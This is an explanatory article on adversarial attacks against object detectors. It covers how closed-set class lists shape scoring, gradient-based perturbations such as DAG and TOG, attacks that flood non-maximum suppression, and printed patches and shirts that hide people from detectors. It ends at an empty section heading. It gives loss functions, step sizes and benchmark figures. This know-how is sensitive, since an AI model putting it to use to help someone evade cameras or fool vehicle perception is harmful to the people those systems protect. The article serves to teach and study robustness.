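# Adversarial attacks on object detectors and the role of the fixed class list

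## How a detector turns an image into labelled boxes

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a set of rectangles, called boxes. Each box has a label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers, robot builders and operators of surveillance cameras use detectors to locate people and things in video. An adversarial attack on a detector is a change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, computed to make the detector's output wrong. After a successful attack, the detector may draw no box around a pedestrian, label a stop sign as some other object, or report a car on empty road.

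Most published attacks target closed-set detectors, which can only assign labels from a class list fixed before training. The best-known list has 80 classes and comes from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. A detector with this list can box a bus or a zebra but has no output for a wheelchair, so an attacker cannot make it report one. Training teaches the detector to treat everything off the list as background and ignore it. An attacker can therefore keep a pedestrian from being detected by making the detector classify the pedestrian as background. How hard this is depends partly on how the detector computes its scores.

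### One street photograph, step by step

Suppose a camera takes a 1000 by 600 pixel photograph of a street with a pedestrian, a parked car and a pram. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes an old detector that is easy to follow because it does in separate steps what many later designs do in one pass.

The photograph first goes through a stack of convolutional layers, called the backbone, which slide small filters across it. The backbone produces a feature map, a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 cells for a photograph of this size. Each cell contains a few hundred numbers that describe the patterns around that spot in the photograph.

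The detector next places nine candidate boxes, called anchors, at every cell, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 for the whole photograph. A small network gives each anchor an objectness score and four corrections that move and stretch the box. Many of these boxes cover the same thing, so the detector has to remove duplicates, and it measures their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a predicted box has the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The two share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

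Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses intersection over union (IoU) to remove duplicate boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Ren and colleagues used a limit of 0.7, which left about 2,000 candidates per image, and at test time they passed at most the 300 highest-scoring ones to the next stage.

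A component introduced in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) then computes class scores for each surviving candidate. It cuts the matching piece out of the feature map, shrinks it to a fixed size and produces one score for each class on the list plus one for background. It also produces a separate set of four box corrections for each listed class. With COCO's 80 classes, that makes 81 scores and 320 corrections per candidate.

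Finally, the detector drops boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the operator, and a second round of NMS removes duplicates among the labelled boxes. If three "person" boxes with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60 all cover the pedestrian, only the 0.92 box stays. Girshick runs this round separately for each class, so a "bicycle" box on the same pedestrian would also stay. The final output for the street photograph is a "person" box, a "car" box and, ideally, no box for the pram.

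The class list affects several of these steps, not only the last. It fixes the number of class outputs, and Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, count the need to set this number in advance among the structural limits of current detectors. It also separates boxes by class before they compete in NMS. Even the objectness score depends on the list, because Ren and colleagues define objectness in a footnote as membership in a set of object classes as opposed to background. A COCO detector should therefore give a pram low objectness, even though a pram is an object, because prams are not on COCO's class list.

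### How a dataset decides what counts as background

COCO's 2017 edition has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with an average of about seven labelled objects per image. Its class list includes many things found on a street, such as person, bicycle, car, bus, truck, traffic light, stop sign, fire hydrant, parking meter and bench, but not tree, kerb, traffic cone or pram. PASCAL VOC, an older dataset that attack papers also use often, has only 20 classes. Stop sign is not one of them, so a detector trained on VOC learns to ignore the stop signs that one trained on COCO would label.

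The network learns to ignore the pram because of how training labels anchors. In Faster R-CNN, an anchor is a positive example if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is a negative example if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3, and training skips anchors in between. Nobody drew a box around the pram, so the anchors on it are negatives, just like those on bare asphalt. Training uses a random sample of 256 anchors per image, and whenever the sample includes an anchor on the pram, the update lowers the objectness the network computes for pram-like patterns.

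Girshick selects background examples for the classifying stage differently, taking candidates whose best IoU with a labelled box lies between 0.1 and 0.5. These candidates show the surroundings or badly cropped parts of listed objects, and they make up three quarters of the stage's training examples. The "background" class in such a detector therefore includes prams and asphalt, as well as boxes that contain only half a pedestrian.

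A detector may still label objects that aren't on its class list. A pram has wheels and a frame, so its highest-scoring class may well be "bicycle". Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, compared their own detector, YOLO, with Fast R-CNN. Both mistook background for objects even with no attacker involved, but YOLO did so less than half as often.

### Three ways to compute a score

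Faster R-CNN puts all classes and the background into one competition. The network produces a raw number z for each of the K listed classes and a further one, z_0, for background, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The class probabilities add up to 1, so if the raw score for background rises, the probability of "person" falls, even if the raw score for "person" stays the same.

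The first YOLO has no background entry in its class scores. It divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, and multiplies two quantities. One is a box confidence, which training pushes toward zero wherever there is no labelled object and toward the IoU with the true box wherever there is one. The other is the probability of each class on the assumption that the cell contains an object:

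score for class i = Pr(class i | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

A box with a confidence of 0.9 and a conditional probability of 0.8 for "person" scores 0.72, the product of the two. If the confidence drops to 0.1, no class can score above 0.1, however clearly the pixels show a pedestrian. This confidence, also called objectness, is therefore an obvious target for attacks that hide objects. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues several that aim at it.

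A later version, *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), kept the objectness score but replaced softmax with an independent yes-or-no classifier for each class. It did so because softmax assumes that each box has exactly one correct class, and some datasets label the same figure both "woman" and "person". For COCO, the network outputs 4 box coordinates, 1 objectness score and 80 class scores for every candidate, so the class list is built into the network's output.

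YOLOv8 dropped objectness. *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) describes a network with one branch for the classes, another for the box, and no separate objectness branch. *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (2024) reports that training uses binary cross-entropy for the classes. Each class therefore has its own score between 0 and 1, given by the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the scores need not add up to a fixed total. A prediction counts as background when all 80 scores stay below the threshold. Because there is no background score to raise, an attacker who wants to hide an object has to lower every class score that would otherwise pass the threshold, which affects how much the attack must change the scores.

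DETR-type detectors return to softmax but organise the candidates differently. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) gave the network a fixed number of slots, called object queries, with far more slots than there are objects in a normal image. Each slot outputs one box and one probability distribution over the listed classes plus an extra class, "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing that fits best overall in class and position. With 100 slots and two labelled objects, the correct answer for the other 98 slots is "no object". These slots would otherwise dominate the class error, so training divides the weight of their class error by ten.

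Carion and colleagues write that "no object" plays a similar role to background in older detectors, and for the pram the outcome is the same. But the extra class also lets the network learn to suppress duplicates, so it needs no NMS. If two slots both land on the pedestrian, only one can have the label, and training pushes the other toward "no object". Recent YOLO models have borrowed the idea. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a one-to-one output of this sort next to a conventional one, and the model can run without NMS. They also write that most detectors built on convolutional networks still depend on NMS, and that YOLO models remain the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. The second claim comes from a vendor, since Ultralytics makes those models, but it is not implausible. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained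 Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) already covers a further generation, YOLO27.

### Counting hits and misses

Researchers measure an attack's effect by comparing the detector's performance before and after it, usually using average precision (AP). Suppose the test photographs contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five "person" boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, boxes 1, 2 and 4 each match a different pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.5. Boxes 3 and 5 match none, and one pedestrian has no box. At each correct box, the share of boxes so far that are correct is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed pedestrian contributes zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

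Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth this calculation. They then average over classes, often calling the result mean average precision (mAP), and COCO's version also averages over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The largest YOLOv3 model scores 57.9 percent when an IoU of 0.5 is enough but 33.0 percent on COCO's average, because many of its boxes are roughly right and few are exact. Redmon and Farhadi, who acknowledged that the looser measure favours their model, cited a finding that people can hardly tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

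Their other complaint, that AP depends only on the order of the boxes within each class, is more directly relevant to attacks. If an attack cut every "person" score to a tenth of its value, the order and the AP would stay the same, provided the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes. But a detector in use with a score threshold of 0.5 would return no pedestrians.

Many attack papers therefore report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack achieves its aim. ASR is easier to understand than AP but harder to compare across studies, because researchers have to define success for each one. For example, a detector might find both pedestrians in each of ten photographs before an attack hides both in four photographs, one in another four, and neither in the last two. The attack has hidden 12 of 20 pedestrians, an ASR of 60 percent. The ASR is 40 percent if an attack succeeds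 only when every box in a photograph vanishes, a rule that Nguyen and colleagues found in one of the papers they reviewed. It is 80 percent if one missing pedestrian per photograph is enough.

### How an attacker computes an error

Attackers and the people who train the network both use gradients. A gradient gives how much a small increase in each of many adjustable numbers would raise or lower some result. During training, engineers compute the gradient of the detector's error with respect to the network's weights, then adjust the weights to reduce the error while keeping the photographs fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to alter the image, producing what is called an adversarial example.

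Nguyen and colleagues write the task as a search for the change δ that minimises

L_adv(x + δ, y; Θ), subject to d(x + δ, x) < ε

Here x is the original image, y the correct boxes and labels, and Θ the network's weights. The adversarial loss L_adv is a number that gets smaller as the attacker gets closer to the goal. To hide a pedestrian, the attacker could use the highest "person" score on that pedestrian as the loss. The condition on the right keeps the changed image within a distance ε of the original, so that people do not notice the change. A typical attack runs the detector, computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, brings any pixel beyond the limit back within it, and repeats. For a printed patch, the attacker uses a different condition that allows only the pixels inside the patch to change, but by as much as printing allows.

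All this assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to compute gradients. Researchers call this white-box access. The assumption is realistic for a product built on a freely downloadable model, but much less so for a manufacturer's private one. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and read the resulting boxes and scores. Nguyen and colleagues also use "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the weights can use many queries to estimate which changes help, or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it works on the target too, which is called transfer. According to Liang and colleagues, one reason an attack might transfer is that many detectors share the same backbone.

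The attacker's loss depends on the aim of the attack. A hiding attack tries to leave an object without a box. It lowers the objectness score if the detector has one, raises the background score if there is one, and otherwise lowers the class scores. A mislabelling attack keeps the box but raises the score of a wrong class above that of the right one. A creation attack raises scores where there is no object. Nguyen and colleagues call these three outcomes vanishing, miscategorization and fabrication. They also describe a variant of fabrication in which the attacker produces so many false boxes that NMS takes too long and the system falls behind its video feed.

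An attacker can hide an object without choosing a target class, because every closed-set detector has some way to return nothing. The other two aims require a target from the class list. For example, an attacker can try to make a detector label a stop sign as any of COCO's other 79 classes, but not as a speed-limit sign, because COCO has no such class.

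## Small pixel changes across the whole image

Some of the earliest attacks on detectors changed nearly every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for people to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. They already knew how to compute one for an image classifier, a network that gives a whole photograph a single label. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to change one set of class scores, but a detector computes scores for hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes. An object stays in the output if even one of its boxes keeps the right label and a high enough score.

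Duplicate boxes therefore act as spares. In the earlier example, the pedestrian has three "person" boxes, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. If an attacker lowers the 0.92 to 0.1, NMS keeps the 0.85 box instead, and the detector still finds the pedestrian. To hide the pedestrian when the score threshold is 0.5, the attacker has to find a single change to the pixels that pushes all three scores below 0.5.

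### Dense Adversary Generation

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) attacked a large set of boxes at once. They called the method Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and tested it on Faster R-CNN models trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes.

DAG first collects the boxes it will attack. Faster R-CNN normally passes about 300 candidate boxes to its classifying stage, but fooling only those is not enough, because the altered image produces different candidates, which the detector may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU limit of the first NMS round from 0.7 to 0.9, which left about 3,000 candidates. Most boxes that could fit an object then lie only a few pixels from one that DAG is attacking, so the error tends to carry over to them. DAG keeps only the candidates that overlap a real object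 with an IoU above 0.1 and score above 0.1 for its class.

DAG then picks a wrong label for every box by shuffling the class list so that no class keeps its own place. If the shuffle pairs "dog" with "train", every box on a dog gets "train" as its target. The list has 21 entries, the 20 VOC classes plus background, so in each image one VOC class gets background as its target. For objects of that class, DAG is in effect a hiding attack.

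The loss adds up, over all N boxes, the gap between the right and the wrong score:

L = Σ_n [ f_right(X, t_n) − f_wrong(X, t_n) ]

Here X is the image, t_n is the nth box, and f is the raw class score before softmax. A box on a dog with a score of 8 for "dog" and 1 for "train" adds 7 to the loss. Once the "train" score is higher than the "dog" score, the box's contribution is negative and the detector no longer labels it correctly.

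In each round, DAG computes the gradient only for boxes that still have the right label. It scales the gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, adds it to the image and checks all the boxes again. It stops when no box has the right label, or after 150 rounds. Xie and colleagues reported averages for two models, both between 41 and 47 rounds, and fewer than 1 percent of images still had correctly labelled boxes at the end.

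On 4,952 test photographs, DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone from 69.1 to 5.9 percent. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, mAP fell only to 68.7 percent, so the effect comes from their pattern, not their size. The pattern is also specific to the network. Perturbations computed on a model with a different backbone, ZFNet, reduced the VGG model's mAP only to 66.0 percent.

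### TOG: one loop for three kinds of error

DAG needs a detector with a separate candidate stage, because it has to loosen the NMS in that stage. YOLO and other one-pass detectors don't have one. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, proposed a family of attacks that works on both types, since it uses only the loss that engineers minimise to train the detector. TOG stands for targeted adversarial objectness gradient. Its update rule is

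x_(t+1) = Π [ x_t − α · sign(∇L*(x_t)) ]

where x_t is the image after t rounds, ∇L* is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. Π brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.

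Chow and colleagues used ε = 0.031, α = 0.008 and ten rounds, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, the limit is about 8 and the step about 2. Suppose the red value of one pixel starts at 120 and every gradient step is downward. After three rounds the value is about 114. A fourth full step would take it just past the limit, so Π sets it to about 112, where it stays for the remaining six rounds. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change every value in the image by about 8.

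The attacker chooses the kind of error through the loss. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, a follow-up paper, set out the choices most clearly:

| Aim | Loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects | objectness loss, with "no objects" as the correct answer | lower it |
| Create false objects | the same loss | raise it |
| Change labels | full training loss, with the detected boxes and wrong labels as the correct answer | lower it |
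| Cause any error | full training loss, with the true objects as the correct answer | raise it |

Attacks that hide objects and attacks that create false ones differ only in whether they lower or raise the same loss. In YOLOv3, when the correct answer is "no objects", a candidate with objectness C adds −log(1 − C) to that loss, which is 2.30 for an objectness of 0.9 and 0.11 for 0.1. Lowering the total pushes down the objectness of every candidate in the image, including the spare ones, and raising it pushes objectness up even on empty road.

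To change labels, the attacker has to pick target classes from the class list. For each object, Chow and colleagues tried the class with the lowest probability and the class with the second highest. In one example, they made the detector label a stop sign as an umbrella, which is on COCO's list, and the detector still found the car next to the sign.

On COCO, attacks that hid objects cut YOLOv3's mAP from 54.9 to 0.5 percent, those that created false objects cut it to 5.9, and those that relabelled objects as the least likely class cut it to 0.9. Chow and colleagues also computed a single universal perturbation to hide objects in any image. For one YOLOv3 model trained on VOC, the perturbation took eight hours to prepare but only about a thousandth of a second to apply. It cut that model's mAP only to 20.4 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for perturbations computed separately for each image.

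### Attacks on non-maximum suppression

Another attack, Daedalus, published in 2021, floods the output by making NMS fail to delete duplicates. It shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and raises their confidence scores. Consider two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres are 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes one of them. If an attacker shrinks both to 10 by 10 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap and both survive. Doing this to thousands of candidate boxes fills the image with small false detections.

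Phantom Sponges, from 2023, uses a similar loss to slow the system down. Its universal perturbation is designed to make the detector pass as many boxes as possible to NMS while keeping the real detections intact, so an operator might see correct boxes that arrive too late. NMS compares boxes in pairs, and if none overlap enough to be deleted, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, from 4,950 pairs for 100 boxes to about 50 million for 10,000.

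Because NMS usually runs separately for each class, the best choice of labels depends on the attacker's aim. Spreading boxes over many classes helps fill the output. With COCO's list, up to 80 perfectly overlapping boxes can survive if each has a different label. Putting all the boxes in one class causes more delay. If the 10,000 boxes were instead spread evenly over 80 classes, software that handles each class separately would compare only about 620,000 pairs.

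Neither attack has an obvious target in detectors that run without NMS, such as DETR or YOLO26 in its one-to-one mode. DETR also has a fixed number of output slots, which limits how many false boxes an attacker can create.

### What newer measurements found

The results for DAG and TOG come from their inventors' own tests on old models. Nguyen and colleagues reran several attacks under the same conditions on COCO's 5,000 validation images, with a pixel-change limit of 10 out of 255 and ten rounds. TOG's version for causing any error reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 58.1 to 25.8 percent and YOLOv3's from 52.8 to 21.7 percent. Its hiding version reduced YOLOv3's mAP only to 32.1 percent, whereas Chow and colleagues had reported 0.5 percent under a slightly tighter limit. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may differ from the original ones because they had to rewrite TOG for different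 software and used different trained weights. Still, the gap is too large to treat the near-zero figures as typical of white-box attacks.

They also used EBAD, a 2023 mislabelling attack that combines several substitute models, to compute perturbations on four older detectors, then tested these perturbations on other models. DETR lost 25 percent of its mAP, and the largest version of RTMDet, a newer one-pass detector, lost 10 percent. The larger of two versions of Grounding DINO, which takes text prompts, lost 6 percent. Random noise of the same strength reduced the mAP of these three models by 5.5, 3.8 and 2.5 percent respectively, so the computed pattern accounts for only part of the loss. Losses were larger for small objects. The same Grounding DINO model lost 14 percent on objects under 32 by 32 pixels in area, compared with 3.5 percent on large ones.

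*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger attack, OSFD, which distorts the features inside the backbone instead of aiming at particular labels. Winter and colleagues measured the mAP of seven COCO-trained detectors on the VOC 2007 test photographs at an IoU of 0.5. The table gives mAP in percent for five of them, and the values under attack are calculated from the relative drops in the paper. Winter and colleagues computed the OSFD and Phantom Sponges attacks on YOLOv3. EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as substitutes, queried YOLOv3, and had a pixel limit of 30.

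| Detector | No attack | OSFD | EBAD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 6.6 | 19.3 | 63.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 7.4 | 21.8 | 65.7 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 8.4 | 37.0 | 65.5 |
| YOLOX-l | 87.5 | 13.7 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 65.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

Phantom Sponges does little damage here, partly because it tries to preserve real detections and partly because mAP does not measure delay. OSFD nearly disabled four of the five detectors, including three that were not used to compute it. The fifth, DINO (a transformer-based detector, not the text-prompted Grounding DINO), held up far better.

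Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors, but their evidence is limited. DETR, also a transformer, lost about 90 percent of its mAP. DINO fell to 53.6 percent when they computed OSFD on a Mask R-CNN that, like DINO, has a Swin transformer backbone. They never computed an attack on DINO directly, so its white-box robustness is unknown.

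The benchmark also shows that a pixel limit is a poor guide to what people can see. OSFD on YOLOv3 changed no pixel value by more than 7, and its perturbations scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference computed with a neural network. EBAD was allowed changes of up to 10 but scored lower, at 0.11, which means a less visible change.

### Why the attacker needs the image itself

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can edit the image after the camera takes it and before the detector receives it. Someone who uploads photographs to a website that scans them already has this access. For a car or a surveillance camera, the attacker would have to break into the device or its video connection. The perturbation can't be reproduced in the physical scene because it covers the whole image, including the sky, whose colour would have to shift by 8 levels in a pattern aligned with the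 camera's pixels. An attacker without access to the feed has to alter an object instead, for example with a printed patch.

Even when an attacker has access to the model, small changes in processing can undo the attack. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack designed for transformer-based detectors, on DETR. It cut mAP to 13.2 percent when the images stayed at the size AFOG had altered them in, but mAP recovered to 66.6 percent after they resized the same images to their original dimensions. Running the same model in different software can matter as much. They computed TOG's hiding attack on one build of YOLOv3, and it cut that build's mAP from 78.7 to 17.2 percent but another build's only from 75.8 to 66.9 percent.

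An attack on live video has to keep up with the frame rate. Nguyen and colleagues put the minimum for traffic monitoring at ten frames per second, which leaves 0.1 seconds per frame. In their tests, TOG's hiding attack on YOLOv3 took 1.2 seconds per image, and in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD took 44 seconds. Faster methods do most of the computation beforehand. UEA, an attack from 2019, trains a separate network that generates a perturbation for each new image in one pass. It takes at most 0.05 seconds per image, according to an earlier evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A universal perturbation takes even less time to apply. An intruder who controls the feed could also replay footage of an empty street, so a perturbation is mainly useful when a person is watching the same video and would notice the substitution.

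## Printed patches that hide a person or object

An attacker who cannot edit the video can print a computed pattern, called an adversarial patch, and bring it into the scene. The patch has to work in future images, at angles and in light the attacker cannot predict, so researchers compute one patch over hundreds or thousands of images instead of a separate change for each image.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes an attempt to hide a person from YOLOv2, a one-pass detector, using a printed cardboard square about 40 cm wide that the person holds. Much later work builds on its method. Earlier printed attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colours. People vary in clothing, build and posture, and have no obvious fixed spot for a patch.

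### Computing the patch

The training images came from INRIA, a public collection of photographs that mostly show pedestrians at full length. COCO has more variety, but its annotators labelled even a lone hand as a person, so there is no consistent place to put the patch.

Thys and colleagues first ran YOLOv2 on the unaltered images and recorded every "person" box, so nobody had to label the images by hand. An attacker could use footage from the camera they want to fool. Thys and colleagues expected this to give a stronger patch for that scene but did not test it.

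The patch starts as random colours. In each round, the program makes a copy of the patch for every person box, randomly rotates it by up to 20 degrees either way, resizes it, shifts its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It pastes each copy at a fixed position inside its box, runs the detector on a batch of these images, and computes the gradient of the people's remaining scores with respect to the patch's pixels. A small step against that gradient lowers the scores, and the next round begins with the improved patch.

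Researchers call the random changes expectation over transformation. In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch P that minimises

E_(x,t) [ L(A(x, P, t)) ]

where x is a training image, t is a random combination of changes, A pastes the changed patch into the image, L is the loss, and E stands for the average over images and changes. A pattern that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the camera's would fail in most rounds, so its average loss would stay high. The average therefore favours patterns that survive a tilt or a shadow. The program also has to compute gradients through the rotation and scaling, because otherwise it could not work out how to adjust the original patch.

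### The three terms of the loss

The full loss has three parts:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

The detection term, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image. The other two terms keep the patch printable and smooth, and Thys and colleagues set the weights of these terms, α and β, by experiment.

L_nps, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each pixel's colour in the patch and the closest colour in a list of colours that a printer can produce. For example, with colour values from 0 to 1, if a pixel is pure green, (0, 1, 0), and the closest printable green is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the pixel adds the straight-line distance between them, 0.37, to the score. Without this term, the patch could depend on bright screen colours that come out duller on paper.

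L_tv, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

L_tv = Σ_(i,j) √[ (p_(i,j) − p_(i+1,j))² + (p_(i,j) − p_(i,j+1))² ]

The total variation term penalises pixel-sized detail, which printers and cameras blur. In a greyscale patch, each pixel of a fine black-and-white checkerboard adds 1.41 to the term, while a pixel in a plain area adds nothing.

There is less evidence that the printability and smoothness terms help than their wide use suggests. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) found that a patch made by the 2019 method cut YOLOv2's AP on INRIA to 24.97 percent, while one made without the printability term cut it only to 44.60 percent. This is surprising because removing a constraint should, if anything, make the digital attack easier. They compared only one patch of each kind, so the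 difference may come from the training run. The smoothness term made almost no difference to their digital results.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did find that smoothness made their patch more effective against one of three detectors. When they removed the smoothness term, Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack rose from 29.3 to 37.8 percent, while the results for YOLOv5 and SSD, an older one-pass detector, changed by less than 1.5 points. Neither paper gives figures for paper prints made with and without the terms.

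### Class score, objectness or both

YOLOv2 gives every candidate box an objectness score and a probability for each class, so a hiding attack can lower the probability of "person", the objectness, or the product of the two. Thys and colleagues computed a patch for each option and pasted it onto the people in the INRIA test images. The recall in the table is the share of people YOLOv2 still detected at a score threshold of 0.4.

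| Patch | AP (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise | 94.0 | 87.1 |
| Lowers the class score | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Lowers the product | 42.8 | 39.3 |
| Lowers objectness | 25.5 | 26.5 |

The first row is 100 because the detector's own output on the unaltered images served as the correct answer. The noise patch hid 13 of every 100 people just by covering part of the body. The class-score patch hid only about 10 more than the noise patch did, and the objectness patch hid about 61 more.

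Thys and colleagues observed that lowering the class score tends to turn "person" into another class on COCO's list. Lowering the product of objectness and class score can have the same effect. If a box has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81. Cutting the "person" probability to 0.1 lowers the product to 0.09, but the objectness is still 0.9, so the detector can give the box another label. One patch computed on the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues inferred, but did not test, that such a patch would work less well on detectors trained without a teddy-bear class, so the class list may affect which detectors a patch works on. They found the patch computed on objectness less specific to any one class.

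Newer detectors such as YOLOv8 have no objectness score for an attacker to lower, but this doesn't appear to protect them. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, computed patches directly on YOLOv8 and tested them on INRIA. YOLOv8's mAP was 16.2 percent under their version of the 2019 method and 7.4 percent under their own method, TriPatch. One likely reason the patches still work is that YOLOv8 scores each class independently, so an attacker can lower the "person" score without raising the score of any other class.

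Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the printed patch and reported that it generally worked well, but they gave no success rate. The patch had to be in the position used in training, and in the digital tests most failures occurred when it was off centre. They noted that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### From digital tests to posters and shirts

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, measured both transfer and the loss of effect in print. They also changed the detection term. The highest score in an image comes from a single box, so a loss based on it gives the attacker no direct information about the spare boxes that also cover the person. Wu and colleagues instead added up a penalty over all candidate boxes:

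L = Σ_i max(S_i + 1, 0)²

S_i is the raw score of box i, and a positive value means the detector finds an object or person there. Boxes with raw scores of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −3 add 9, 2.25, 0.25 and 0 to the sum. The strongest detections therefore have the most influence on the patch, borderline ones have some, and boxes that already score far too low to appear in the output have none.

The patches were trained on 10,000 COCO images that contained people. The table gives the AP for "person" on several detectors, with each patch pasted digitally onto the people. R50-C4 and R50-FPN are two versions of Faster R-CNN.

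| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | R50-C4 | R50-FPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey square | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| R50-C4 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| R50-FPN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| Three detectors together | 13.4 | 29.8 | 21.1 | 24.2 |

The grey square shows how much of the damage comes from covering the body. On R50-C4, it causes more than half the drop that any computed patch does. The patch computed on R50-C4 cut YOLOv3's AP by 24 points, and the grey square cut it by 16.

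Patches also transferred unevenly between detectors. The YOLOv2 patch worked well on every detector, and on both versions of Faster R-CNN it was more effective than the patch computed on that version. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN were much less effective against YOLOv3. A patch computed on three detectors together was no more effective than the YOLOv2 patch on any of these four models.

A patch made for one class can hide objects of another class better than that class's own patch does. Wu and colleagues put patches on objects from PASCAL VOC's 20 classes. With the patch computed on people, AP was 8.3 for horses and 13.5 for buses. With the horse patch, AP for horses was 27.9, and with the bus patch, AP for buses was 18.4. A plain grey square gave an AP of 22.7 for horses, so the horse patch harmed horse detection less than a blank one did. Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch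 generalises because people appear in photographs alongside most other classes.

The printed tests used 630 photographs, including controls, of a person holding posters at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. An attack counted as successful if the person got no box at all, and as partly successful if a box covered less than half of the person. The computed posters clearly outperformed a white poster and a poster of a similar-looking Seurat painting, but they were less effective than the digital patches. The YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down, so the effect depends on the specific pattern and not just on having something colourful in front of the body.

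In the poster tests, random changes during training also had mixed effects. A patch trained with resizing as the only random change did worse than the standard patch on AP, but the gap was smaller on success rate. A patch trained with simulated crumpling did worse than one trained without it, and Wu and colleagues think the added distortion made the patch too hard to optimise.

To find out why printing weakens a patch, Wu and colleagues printed 20 COCO photographs, laid small paper patches on the people in them and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" removed the effects of real bodies, large posters and outdoor light, yet the patches did only slightly better than the posters. The team concluded that most of the weakening occurs in the camera, through pixelation, image processing and compression.

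A printed pattern folds and stretches when someone wears it. Wu and colleagues photographed a person in several printed shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, an anchor-free detector, had been the most vulnerable to posters but was quite robust to the shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest that a shirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training images than a poster does. Later designs cover whole garments and vehicles and model the folds or curves directly.

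### A patch that does not touch the object

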